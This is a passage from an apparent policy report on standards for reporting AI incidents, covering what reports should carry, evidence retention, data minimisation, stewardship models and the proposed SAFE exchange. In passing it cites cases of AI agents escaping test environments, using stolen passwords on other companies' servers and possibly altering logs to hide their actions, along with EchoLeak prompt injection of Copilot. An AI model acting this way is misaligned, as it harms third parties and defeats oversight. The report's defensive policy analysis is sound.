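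For AI, the common part could be close to the message Northgate sent. SB 53's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Northgate's message already has the date and the basic facts. It would need fields for internal use and for the legal reasons, which would differ for each authority. The company could write the shared part once, attach a few lines for each recipient, and send everything by the earliest deadline that applied.

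The laws leave some room for this. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a suitable federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. The European Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's common framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. For now, though, the EU has separate templates for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

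Many countries have no settled arrangement that a live channel could connect to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The rest would find it easier to adopt a format that other authorities already used than to invent one, but each would still have to appoint someone to receive the messages.

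## What should the channel not carry?

The records that best explain an AI safety event often contain other people's secrets, so a channel that carried everything an investigator might want could itself cause harm. Whoever receives the messages will also have to keep them safe.

### What a full trace gives away

A full trace of Northgate's agent would include the password it used at 02:16. The trace might also include the file of customer addresses, because the model reads the results of its own commands. If Northgate attached the trace to its notification, it would give the authority a working password and possibly another copy of the stolen data.

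*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists what a complete activity log contains, including users' prompts, the web pages the model read, its reasoning and its actions. Any of these can hold personal data or a customer's business secrets. A log may also hold credentials for a good reason. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends tracking the authentication tokens that an agent's tools use, which work much like passwords, because they help show whose authority the agent acted on.

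Reports of dangerous capability raise a different problem. Suppose a model gives a user workable instructions for making a nerve agent. An authority needs to know quickly which model did so and whether the developer has blocked the user. But if the report included the conversation, anyone who stole the report would have the instructions, and these would stay dangerous, unlike a password, which Harrow Freight can cancel.

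Data protection law also limits what a report can include. The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, requires data minimisation, which means an organisation should handle only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An authority that counts escapes doesn't need the names in Harrow Freight's file. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that detailed logging conflicts with data minimisation, and that researchers have not yet studied the trade-off in depth.

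Telemetry formats leave much of this to the companies that use them. OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts optional but, as the software vendor TrueFoundry points out, it doesn't specify how long a company keeps the text, who may read it or what legal basis the company has. A reporting standard would have to specify these things for anything that leaves the company.

### Surveillance and theft

A channel from AI developers to governments could become a way to monitor what people write. In the example of the developer with 10 million sessions a day, the detector wrongly flags about 10,000 of them. If every automatic alert included the conversation, the authority would receive more than 3.6 million harmless conversations a year. Two human checks would reduce that to about 700.

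A government could also widen the trigger. Wei and Heim report that a 2023 Chinese regulation requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government. Such a trigger depends on what people write, and it covers more whenever the government bans more speech. A trigger based on outside effects, such as entry to another company's server, would be much harder to use against ordinary users.

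Security experts made a similar objection to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. While the Act was still a draft, R Street Institute's open letter, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of government agencies would gain a real-time database of unfixed flaws. It said that intelligence services could misuse the database and that it would be "a tempting target for malicious actors". EFF, a digital rights group that signed the letter with 56 experts, feared that governments would add the flaws to their "offensive arsenals".

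The letter asked the EU to ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence or surveillance, and to require reports only once a fix was public. The final law kept a 24-hour deadline. Its article on the reporting platform, the European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024), does not ban intelligence or surveillance use, though it allows some delays in passing reports on.

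The fear of theft has a precedent. In *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), Mozilla disclosed that someone had stolen confidential reports of flaws from its bug database, and said it believed the thief had used them to attack Firefox users. The thief got in through the account of a user with special access, who had apparently used the same password on another website, which leaked it.

Help Net Security's *Hacker had access to sensitive info about Firefox bugs* reports that the attacker learned of 53 severe flaws, 43 of which Mozilla had already fixed. Mozilla fixed seven more within 36 days, but the last three took 131, 157 and 335 days. A live channel would carry reports before the flaws are fixed, when a stolen report is most dangerous.

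In January 2024 an intruder broke into a system at CISA, one of the three agencies behind the US guidance on AI incidents. Chemical plants had used the system to submit lists of dangerous chemicals, assessments of their own weak points and details of staff the government was to check for terrorist links. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says investigators found no evidence that the intruder had taken data or got beyond the first device. Even so, CISA had to notify organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

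CISA couldn't contact the staff directly because it had no authority to collect their addresses, so it asked the plants to notify them. Collecting less data limited what could be stolen but made the victims harder to warn. An AI report that leaves out personal details should therefore name someone at the sending organization who can reach the people affected.

### Leaving the evidence with the sender

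The simplest safeguard is to send a reference to the evidence instead of the evidence itself, as Northgate's message does with the reasoning trace. The example in Anulum's *Safety Event Schema* cites only "trajectory:7". That reference is useless to a thief, but also to an investigator until the sender opens the record. Anulum's format also has a free-text explanation, where a careless programmer could still paste a password, so software that checks such messages would have to search the text for secrets as well as check the fields.

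The investigator loses time by having to ask for the evidence, and must trust the company under investigation to hand over the real record. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, can help with trust because changing the file changes the code. If Northgate put its log's hash in the notification and later handed over an edited log, the two codes wouldn't match. The hash can't show that the log was complete in the first place. It should cover the whole log rather than individual items, because a thief can work out a short item, such as an e-mail address, by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

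The sender must also keep the cited record long enough for someone to ask for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation needs them. It gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies.

A thirty-day retention period would have been too short for the Medicare case. The records from 18 June would have been deleted on 18 July, two days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack that prompted it to review past runs. The AI Act's minimum retention period for high-risk systems is six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

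Longer storage makes the developer's records a better target for intruders. The intruder may be the agent itself, as it was in OpenAI's research network in July. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that an agent could alter logs to hide its actions. A standard could require developers to keep the preserved copy where their agents can't change it, without specifying which storage product they use.

The nerve-agent conversation should probably never leave the developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that developers set up secure access programmes for investigators of severe incidents, including on-site access to models. A qualified official could read the conversation there and report only a conclusion. This would be slow, since few people have the expertise, and other authorities would have to trust the official's judgement or send their own.

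### What redaction hides

A developer could instead send the log with the identifying details removed, but this may not be enough to prevent identification. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, caution that attackers may be able to identify people even in pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. If Northgate wrote "Company A", people in the haulage trade might still recognise Harrow Freight from the date and the type of file.

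Redaction can also remove the information needed to identify an incident's cause. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an e-mail could make Copilot reveal private data. The public advisories left out sensitive details, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* could offer only possible explanations. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for its user's request, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These failures might need different fixes. To tell them apart and judge Microsoft's patch, an investigator would need the e-mail, the model's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed.

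Even published totals can reveal confidential information. If an authority publishes the number of reports in a category only once there are at least five, a company could file four false reports in an empty category. If a total then appeared, the company would know that somebody else had filed a real report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns of this kind of attack, in which a company uses invented reports to learn about a competitor's incident.

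Checking who sends each report would make the trick harder, but it takes time. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company's representative can submit up to 20 notifications before anyone has to verify their connection to the company. This limit is sensible for urgent warnings, as long as unverified reports don't count towards published totals.

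### Who needs which details?

Encryption can limit who reads a message. The sender encrypts it with a separate key for each named recipient, and the platform passes on text it can't read. CISA had encrypted the chemical plants' data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. Encryption wouldn't have stopped the theft at Mozilla, because the attacker logged in as someone entitled to read the reports. A second login step might have stopped it, and ENISA requires that step for people who file reports on its platform.

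Nobody can search encrypted messages for a pattern, so an authority has to decrypt them before it can compare incidents. Senders also can't encrypt a message for victims they haven't identified, such as the owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package from Anthropic's test.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, recipients get different amounts of detail. Normally, a national response team and ENISA receive the full notification at the same time. The team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and gives market regulators the parts they need.

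In a few exceptional cases, such as when spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first learns only that a notification exists, what the product is, the general nature of the attack, and that the manufacturer has cited security grounds for withholding the rest. ENISA can recommend releasing the full details if it sees a risk to the whole EU market, but it has to judge that risk from this limited information. The experts' letter argues that even a short notice can reveal too much, because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists may be able to find it.

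For the Northgate event, the details might be divided like this:

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Freight | Server, times, actions and account used | Find out how the agent escaped |
| Other developers | The fault in the proxy, with no victim named | Check that the victim has been warned |
| Public authority | Times, affected company, containment, log reference and hash | Establish the cause without asking Northgate |
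| Investigator | Full logs on request, without working passwords | Recover anything Northgate never recorded |
| Public | A short account once the danger has passed | Check the account independently |

The letter's proposal to wait for a fix would suit the public version but would be useless for Harrow Freight, which needs the warning while the stolen password still works.

### One store or many?

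The EU chose a central platform for the Cyber Resilience Act, with entry points for each country. It has operated since 11 September 2026, and manufacturers don't have to notify several authorities separately. A similar central store of full AI reports would let an analyst search every case together. If two developers reported that agents had escaped through the same package server, the analyst could notice the link the same day. But one break-in could expose every unfixed weakness in the store, and the logs.

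With distributed storage, each developer keeps its own evidence and a shared index holds only short notices. Someone who stole the index would learn which companies had incidents and roughly what happened, but would get no passwords or conversations. However, an investigator comparing incidents at 12 developers would have to make 12 requests and read 12 kinds of log.

The notices would also need enough detail to be matched with each other. The name of OpenAI's package server could have connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's, but the phrase "unauthorised access" alone would not have. Server and account names help with matching, but they are also the details a cautious company would most want to leave out.

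Logs might also be lost if a developer goes out of business. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses a similar problem by requiring importers and distributors who learn that a manufacturer has closed to tell the authorities and, where possible, the users of its products. An AI standard could require a closing developer to deposit its preserved evidence with the authority.

Distributed storage is the better default for AI because it causes a delay only for the few events that need a full investigation. A central store of full records would put the data from every event at risk.

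### When the developer can't see

These safeguards all depend on the developer having evidence to protect. Even a company that runs an AI service itself, and so can monitor it, can miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Some customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company doesn't store their data by default. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggests limiting who can have such agreements. A developer could still run a detector during the session and store the alert but not the text. An investigator would know that something happened, but might never learn what the user asked for.

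If a hospital runs a model on its own machines, the developer may receive no records. The hospital is then the natural reporter, and a contract or law could require it to keep logs and notify both the developer and the authority.

Publicly released weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are harder to deal with because they are only a file, and whoever downloads it chooses the software that runs it. A law could require that software to send telemetry to the developer, but users could remove the function. The law would also put everyone who left the telemetry on under surveillance, and it would prescribe how people build their software.

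Other organisations could report some of these events. A company that builds an agent from an open model can log what the agent does, the cloud provider that rents out the machines may notice attacks coming from them, and a victim can report the damage. The Cyber Resilience Act is an example of how to divide the duties. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available takes on the manufacturer's reporting duties for at least the part they affected. Importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about flaws they discover, and also alert the authorities if the risk is significant.

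From 11 December 2027, the Act gives lighter duties to organisations that support open-source projects. They must report exploited flaws only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, and severe incidents only if those affect systems they provide for its development. Under a similar rule for AI, the publisher of an open model would report a break-in at its own servers, but not an attack someone else carried out with the model.

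Extra reporters can fill gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the regulator's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

However, a pilot usually knows that a bird has hit the aircraft, while Harrow Freight couldn't tell from its logs that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone which model it used. A form for victims would have to accept "not known" as an answer to both questions. And a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer won't report himself.

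A common channel can be universal only in the sense that anyone who notices an event can report it. It will still miss events that nobody notices. More of those will probably involve models whose developers can't see how people use them, so a low count of reported events for open models wouldn't be evidence that they are safe.

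## Who would maintain the standard?

Victims, cloud providers and developers can share a reporting form only if somebody keeps it up to date. New AI systems will do things that the first edition has no terms for, and mistakes like those in ETSI's machine-readable record will need correcting. A standard's steward is the body that maintains it and decides on changes. The steward would have some power over developers, since making "tool call" a mandatory field, for example, would in effect rule against Eastmoor's agent.

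### How the candidates work

ISO and IEC, the international organisations drafting the standard on incident reports, work through national standards bodies. Each participating country has one vote. This makes the result acceptable in most of the world, but the process is slow. Garris's schedule for ISO/IEC 25870 allows 27 months from the start of the project to publication, and a developer might release several generations of agents in that time.

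ETSI can move faster because its technical committees can approve technical specifications without a vote of national bodies. *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Mueck, 2026) describes these committees as open to experts from all stakeholders. But larger companies pay higher membership fees and have more votes. Mueck chairs ETSI's board and works as an engineer at Intel. Such dual roles are common because companies employ many of the people who understand the technology and can pay them to attend meetings.

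CEN and CENELEC are the European standards bodies for most industries. OpenTelemetry belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OpenTelemetry's contributors propose changes in public, and its maintainers accept or reject them. NIST publishes drafts for comment, but its own staff decide on the final text, whereas governments make that decision at the OECD.

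| Steward | Who votes or decides | How fast text changes | Cost of access | Legal recognition | Funding | Exposure to dominant companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National bodies, one vote each | Years | Usually paid | Where a law or contract cites the text | Members' fees and sales | Moderate, through national experts |
| ETSI | Members for specifications, national bodies for standards the EU requests | Months for a specification, longer for a standard | Free | Can gain legal effect in the EU | Mainly members' fees | High |
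| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies, with weighted votes | Years | Usually paid | Can gain legal effect in the EU | National members and EU grants | Moderate, through national experts |
| OpenTelemetry | Contributors and maintainers | Weeks or months | Free | None of its own | Companies' fees and staff time | High |
| NIST | Its own staff, after public comment | Months | Free | Voluntary unless a law or contract cites the text | US Congress | Lower, but exposed to changes of government |
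| OECD | Member governments, usually by consensus | A year or more | Free | Political, not binding | Member governments | Low |

Most of the candidates that can revise a standard quickly lack legal recognition, and a legislature has good reason to be wary of a text that a few maintainers can change next month. But a format can start with one steward and move to another. SPDX, the Linux Foundation's format for listing the components of a program, became the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021, after about a decade as an open project.

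### What European legal status adds

The AI Act states many of its duties in general terms. The European Commission can ask a European standards body to write a "harmonised standard" that turns them into technical requirements. The presumption of conformity described earlier begins when the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Suppose a listed standard specified a message and a four-hour time limit for reporting "without undue delay". If Northgate sent that message within four hours, an authority that still thought the report inadequate would have to show why. Eastmoor could report in another way, but it would have to prove that its method satisfied the law. Most companies would probably follow the standard to avoid having to prove this, so the fields it contained would matter more than whether it was worded as optional. A field that favours one kind of agent does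 the most harm in a listed standard.

The presumption of conformity would cover only some reporting duties. Article 40 of the Act applies it to the technical requirements for high-risk systems and to the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents. It does not extend to Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so following a harmonised format would not create a presumption that they had met that duty.

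ETSI's incident format can't have this effect in its present form, because it is a technical specification and not a European standard. ETSI could upgrade it to one. In December 2025, it published a European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, based on requirements it had first issued as a specification.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025. Those standards are badly late, and the delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. If the European edition of the logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, appears in June 2027 as forecast, companies will have less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the Commission will still have to list the standard.

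The 2023 request covers subjects such as risk management and logging, but not a format for incident reports. If a new request took as long as that one, the reporting standard would arrive in about 2030.

### The list that nearly lost its funding

Cybersecurity already has a shared reference system, and its history shows how much depends on who pays the organization that maintains it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier, so a researcher in Japan and a hospital in France can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list under a contract from CISA. The US government has always been the list's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

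In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its CVE program contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* gives the contract's value as $57.8 million.

Hours before the extension, some CVE board members announced a separate CVE Foundation to take over the work. They argued that dependence on a single government sponsor threatened the list's survival and neutrality, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports.

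The funding has since become more secure. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2026), members heard in January 2026 that there would be no "funding cliff" in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. Its sources say the list, which used to compete for leftover money, now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

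But the contract is still secret, even from the board. One member has repeatedly asked to read it, and MITRE has refused. The 24-member board mainly gives advice, while MITRE makes the final decisions. Some Europeans remain uneasy about relying on an American contract, and CSO Online reports discussions about amending the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to identifiers managed by ENISA instead.

CISA argues that the list should stay with a government agency, because a private steward would face conflicts of interest and might put shareholders before national security. The Institute for Security and Technology instead proposes a global catalogue, funded by several countries and governed more openly. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into American law. That might protect the list from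 another lapse, but it would tie it more closely to one government. In January, board members discussing earlier draft language from Congress were uncomfortable with highly prescriptive legislation, because flexibility had helped the programme work.

CISA's point about conflicts of interest applies strongly to AI. If the largest developers paid most of the steward's costs, they would be funding the body that defines what counts as a failure of their own systems. Government funding has a different risk. Most of those developers are American, and other countries might doubt that an American agency would write definitions that embarrassed American companies. Funding from several governments, with a published contract, would reduce both problems.

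Another group must also be able to take over if the steward runs out of money. OpenTelemetry's licence lets anyone copy and modify its specifications, so another group could continue the work. ETSI's copyright notice requires written permission to reproduce its text, so a successor would have to negotiate first. A standard that public authorities depend on should be licensed for reuse from the start.

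### A decentralised alternative

GCVE's *Global CVE Allocation System Announced* (2025) appeared on 16 April, the day the CVE contract had been due to run out. GCVE lets many organisations issue identifiers for flaws without asking a central office. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, runs it.

Each participating organisation gets a number, which it puts in every identifier it issues. Slides from CIRCL give the format as GCVE, the organisation's number, the year and a unique code. Organisation 57 might publish a flaw as GCVE-57-2026-0003, and no other organisation could produce the same identifier by accident. GCVE reserves the number 0 for existing CVE entries, so users can keep their old records. Participants also share rules on matters such as publication, but they choose their own policies and can publish from their own servers.

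Losing one organisation would not stop the others. The network is also growing. GCVE (2026) reported seven new numbering organisations between late May and mid-August.

ETSI modelled its AI incident directory on this design, so organisations can synchronise their copies without a central server. GCVE was only 11 months old when ETSI published its specification. ETSI therefore had less evidence for its choice than it suggests by calling the GCVE community "well-established" and saying that GCVE's approach scales effectively.

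ETSI also left out a useful part of GCVE. ETSI's specification defines the term "AI common incident expression identifier" but doesn't give the identifier a format or say who would issue it. Without a common identifier, a reader who finds two reports of a break-in at a haulage company has to work out from the details whether they describe the same event.

An identifier alone wouldn't prevent duplicates. Suppose Northgate reported the Harrow Freight break-in to a repository in one country, and Harrow Freight reported it to a repository in another. Both repositories could issue valid identifiers for the same event under GCVE's rules. GCVE doesn't require a central authority to settle such disagreements, and it leaves users to choose which sources they trust. That works for a security team looking for warnings, but it works less well for an authority counting events, because the total would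 depend on which repositories it trusted.

Haiman Wong of the R Street Institute similarly thinks that GCVE could improve continuity, but that cybersecurity tends to benefit more from harmonised and coordinated sources (Dark Reading, *Europe’s GCVE Raises Concerns Over Fragmentation in Vulnerability Databases*).

Central control hasn't made CVE's records consistent, however. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quotes the specialist Tom Alrich as saying that a large and growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. A company's scanning tool can't easily match such an entry to the company's installed programs. CVE had added more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, and that volume is part of the difficulty.

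The same growth has strained NIST, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries in its own database. In April 2026 it stopped giving every entry the same level of analysis, according to GCVE (2026). It now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to exploit, that matter to the federal government or that affect critical software.

An AI standard could combine the two designs by having many organisations publish reports and one small office link those about the same event. The office wouldn't need to approve reports before publication, so it couldn't delay a warning. If it lost its funding, alerts would still reach their recipients, but counts of events would become less reliable.

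### Should standardisation wait?

Standardising early can lock in immature ideas. A committee that had made OpenTelemetry's AI fields mandatory in early 2025 would already be revising its standard. More seriously, developers might keep building agents with readable reasoning and tool calls because the standard had fields for them.

Early standards can also favour established companies, which have the products a committee will study and the staff to attend its meetings. Once the standard exists, they can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Agarwal and Nene warn that small and medium-sized firms may lack the expertise and money to implement detailed standards, and suggest subsidies and simpler assessment tools.

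Waiting also makes a common standard harder to adopt, because organisations keep building systems while a committee deliberates. The incompatible forms already in use become harder to replace as each acquires software, trained staff and an archive.

The CVE programme recently showed how long even a small inconsistency can last. It had standardised the format of dates in new entries, but older entries still used several formats. The programme was due to begin correcting them in February 2026, when it was more than 25 years old. The change didn't affect the meaning of any date, but it would make many entries appear as modified, so the staff wrote blog posts, briefed working groups and held question sessions to avoid alarming users.

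Software can convert dates between formats, but if AI authorities spend five years collecting reports that omit the detection time, no later standard can recover it.

The case for acting now, rather than waiting, is stronger for facts about the event than for fields that describe how an agent works. The meaning of "server address", for example, is unlikely to change with the next generation of models. Agreeing first on fields for such facts would let authorities start collecting comparable reports while developers continue to experiment.

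### A small core with extensions

The message could have a small, stable core, with everything else in extensions that have their own version numbers. The core would contain the neutral fields from Northgate's message, such as the three times, the affected system and whether the agents have stopped. An extension for language-model agents could hold the tool call and a reference to the reasoning trace. Eastmoor would use a different extension, for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

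The two developers' messages might begin like this:

```
Northgate:  core 1.0 + language-agent 0.4
Eastmoor:   core 1.0 + screen-agent 0.2
```

A recipient that can read only the core would still know when the break-in happened and which server to check. It would keep the extension with the report in case an investigator needed it.

Three likely changes test the design:

| Change | What the steward does | Who has to update |
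|---|---|---|
| Developers rename the field for tool calls | Publishes language-agent 0.5 | Northgate, and recipients that read that extension |
| A new kind of agent appears | Publishes a new extension | Developers of that kind of agent, and recipients that want the detail |
| Companies disagree about what "detected" means | Corrects the definition in the core | Every sender and recipient |

The design handles the first two changes well but does not make the third any easier. The committee therefore has to define the few core fields precisely before publishing them, including the time zone and the event that starts each clock. Publishing these fields late would be better than leaving them vague, because every extension depends on them.

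CVE is testing a similar arrangement. In January its board discussed a pilot in which companies that use other companies' software in their products add their own section to an existing entry, stating whether the flaw affects those products. Participants were to practise in a demonstration system before any of their data became public. The steward of an AI standard could test extensions the same way, using invented events.

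If a field isn't mandatory, many senders will leave it out even when recipients badly need it, as happened with the CVE entries that lack software identifiers. AI developers would have a further reason to leave out an extension that described an embarrassing failure. The rule suggested earlier, that a field is mandatory if the information exists, should therefore also apply to extensions.

Extensions can also cause the incompatibility they are meant to limit. Five developers might each publish an extension for tool calls, with different names for the same facts. Or the largest developer's extension might become so common that recipients' software rejects reports without it. The steward would need the power to merge overlapping extensions, and a field should have to pass the neutrality test before it moves into the core.

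### Dividing the work

No candidate has to do all of this. According to Garris's slides, the ISO/IEC draft doesn't specify who should own or operate a reporting system. Agarwal and Nene divide AI governance as a whole into five layers, assigning laws to governments, standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, assessment tools to researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors. They think a single regulator for all five layers might be impractical and counterproductive, since hospitals and telecoms companies, for example, already have different regulators.

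For a reporting channel, the division might look like this:

| Part | Possible steward | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Core message format | ETSI at first, then ISO/IEC once the core is stable | ETSI can publish soon and free of charge, and ISO/IEC gives wider acceptance |
| Extensions | An open-source project such as OpenTelemetry | The people who build agents can revise the fields as designs change |
| Vocabulary | Government institutes from several countries, with the OECD coordinating | They can consult confidential reports when they decide borderline cases |
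| Triggers, deadlines and recipients' duties | Legislatures and public authorities | They can impose duties and answer to voters for them |

A new edition of the core every few years might be enough, but the vocabulary would need new terms whenever agents did something unfamiliar. Medicine updates the two separately. The maintainers of the MedDRA dictionary issue a new version twice a year without revising the format that carries its codes.

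The decisions also call for different kinds of authority. Engineers are well placed to decide how a message should record a time. Whether a developer must report a harmless login within four hours is a political question, and a committee where developers hold many of the votes shouldn't settle it. The Financial Stability Board's format for banks already divides the decisions this way.

Dividing the work can make the parts inconsistent. The ISO/IEC draft already defines an incident more broadly than the OECD does, even though Garris describes backward compatibility with the OECD framework as the draft's guiding principle.

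Such a difference could change the law by accident. Suppose a statute required developers to report every "AI incident" as defined in the shared vocabulary, and the institutes then widened the definition to include near misses. Northgate would have to report every failed attempt to leave its test environment, though no legislature had voted for that. A statute could avoid this by citing a dated version of the vocabulary and letting the authority adopt later versions after consultation.

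Each report should carry a code and the version of the vocabulary that defines it, as the medical format does. If the format instead listed every permitted term, ETSI would have to publish a new edition each time the institutes added one, and until then its checking software would reject valid reports that used the new term. One of the stewards would also have to publish sample reports and test them with each new combination of format and vocabulary versions before developers started using it.

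## Who could enforce the standard, and would companies report honestly?

Most of these stewards can define a message but can't make a developer send one. A legislature can, but in August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which wouldn't rely on legislation. Members would promise to report their agents' misbehaviour to the confidential exchange, which would analyse the reports and warn others.

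### What SAFE's members would promise

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July, six days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, published the draft for comment on 4 August.

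According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The agent's intentions would not matter, so a developer whose agent mistook a real company for part of a simulation would still have to report the break-in.

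A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on its repairs within 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would also have to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, and the 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A cautious legal department could probably cite one of these constraints in most incidents.

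In the Medicare case, a deadline of four business days from 12 August would have fallen on 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency.

Most of the triggers don't depend on how a system is designed, because they concern effects outside the developer's system. The rule on continued probing is weaker because it depends on what the operator suspects, and a company that investigates little will have few suspicions to report.

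The evidence that members must preserve is less neutral, because it includes prompts, tool calls and agent traces, which suit agents built on language models. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the agent's flight recorder, because it can see everything the agent does. Aviation authorities require large aircraft to carry flight recorders and specify what the recorders must capture. If SAFE set similar requirements for the harness, Northgate would already comply, but Eastmoor, which logs only network connections, would have to install something new.

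Reports of near misses may be the most useful. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that nobody publishes anything when an agent probes a boundary and fails, although other companies running similar agents would want to know. Near misses are also the easiest events to hide, because there is no victim to complain.

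The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", which might let them learn of events early but would give them no power to demand more detail.

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. It does not appear to have been adopted since.

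A bigger problem is that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, and Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. But all four 2026 incidents examined earlier came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so SAFE's rules would not have required the developers to report any of them.

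### How NASA gets pilots to confess

SAFE's supporters cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model. Its origin shows how useful near-miss reports can be. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

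The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over as the recipient in 1976. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may telephone for details before removing the names and returning the part of the form that identifies the sender. They issue alerts about urgent hazards and add the anonymised account to a public database.

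The legal protection is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still make a formal finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

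Wei and Heim examined nine such systems from safety-critical industries and described the design choices along seven dimensions. The table compares NASA's system and SAFE on those dimensions.

| Dimension | NASA's system | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from errors | Learning from incidents and recommending controls |
| Sender and recipient | Individuals, to NASA | Mainly organisations, to an independent exchange |
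| Type of incident | Any aviation safety problem | Security incidents and misbehaviour involving AI systems |
| How far the harm has gone | Mostly near misses and unsafe conditions | Incidents and certain near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a waiver as a reward | Voluntary to join, then a condition of membership |
| Anonymity | NASA removes the names | Confidential at first, then a public account where appropriate |
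| After the report | Alerts, research and a public database | Notices, analysis and recommended controls |

The most important difference from aviation reporting is who sends the report. A pilot risks losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it away. A company also risks lawsuits, lost customers and action by several governments, and no single agency can rule all of these out.

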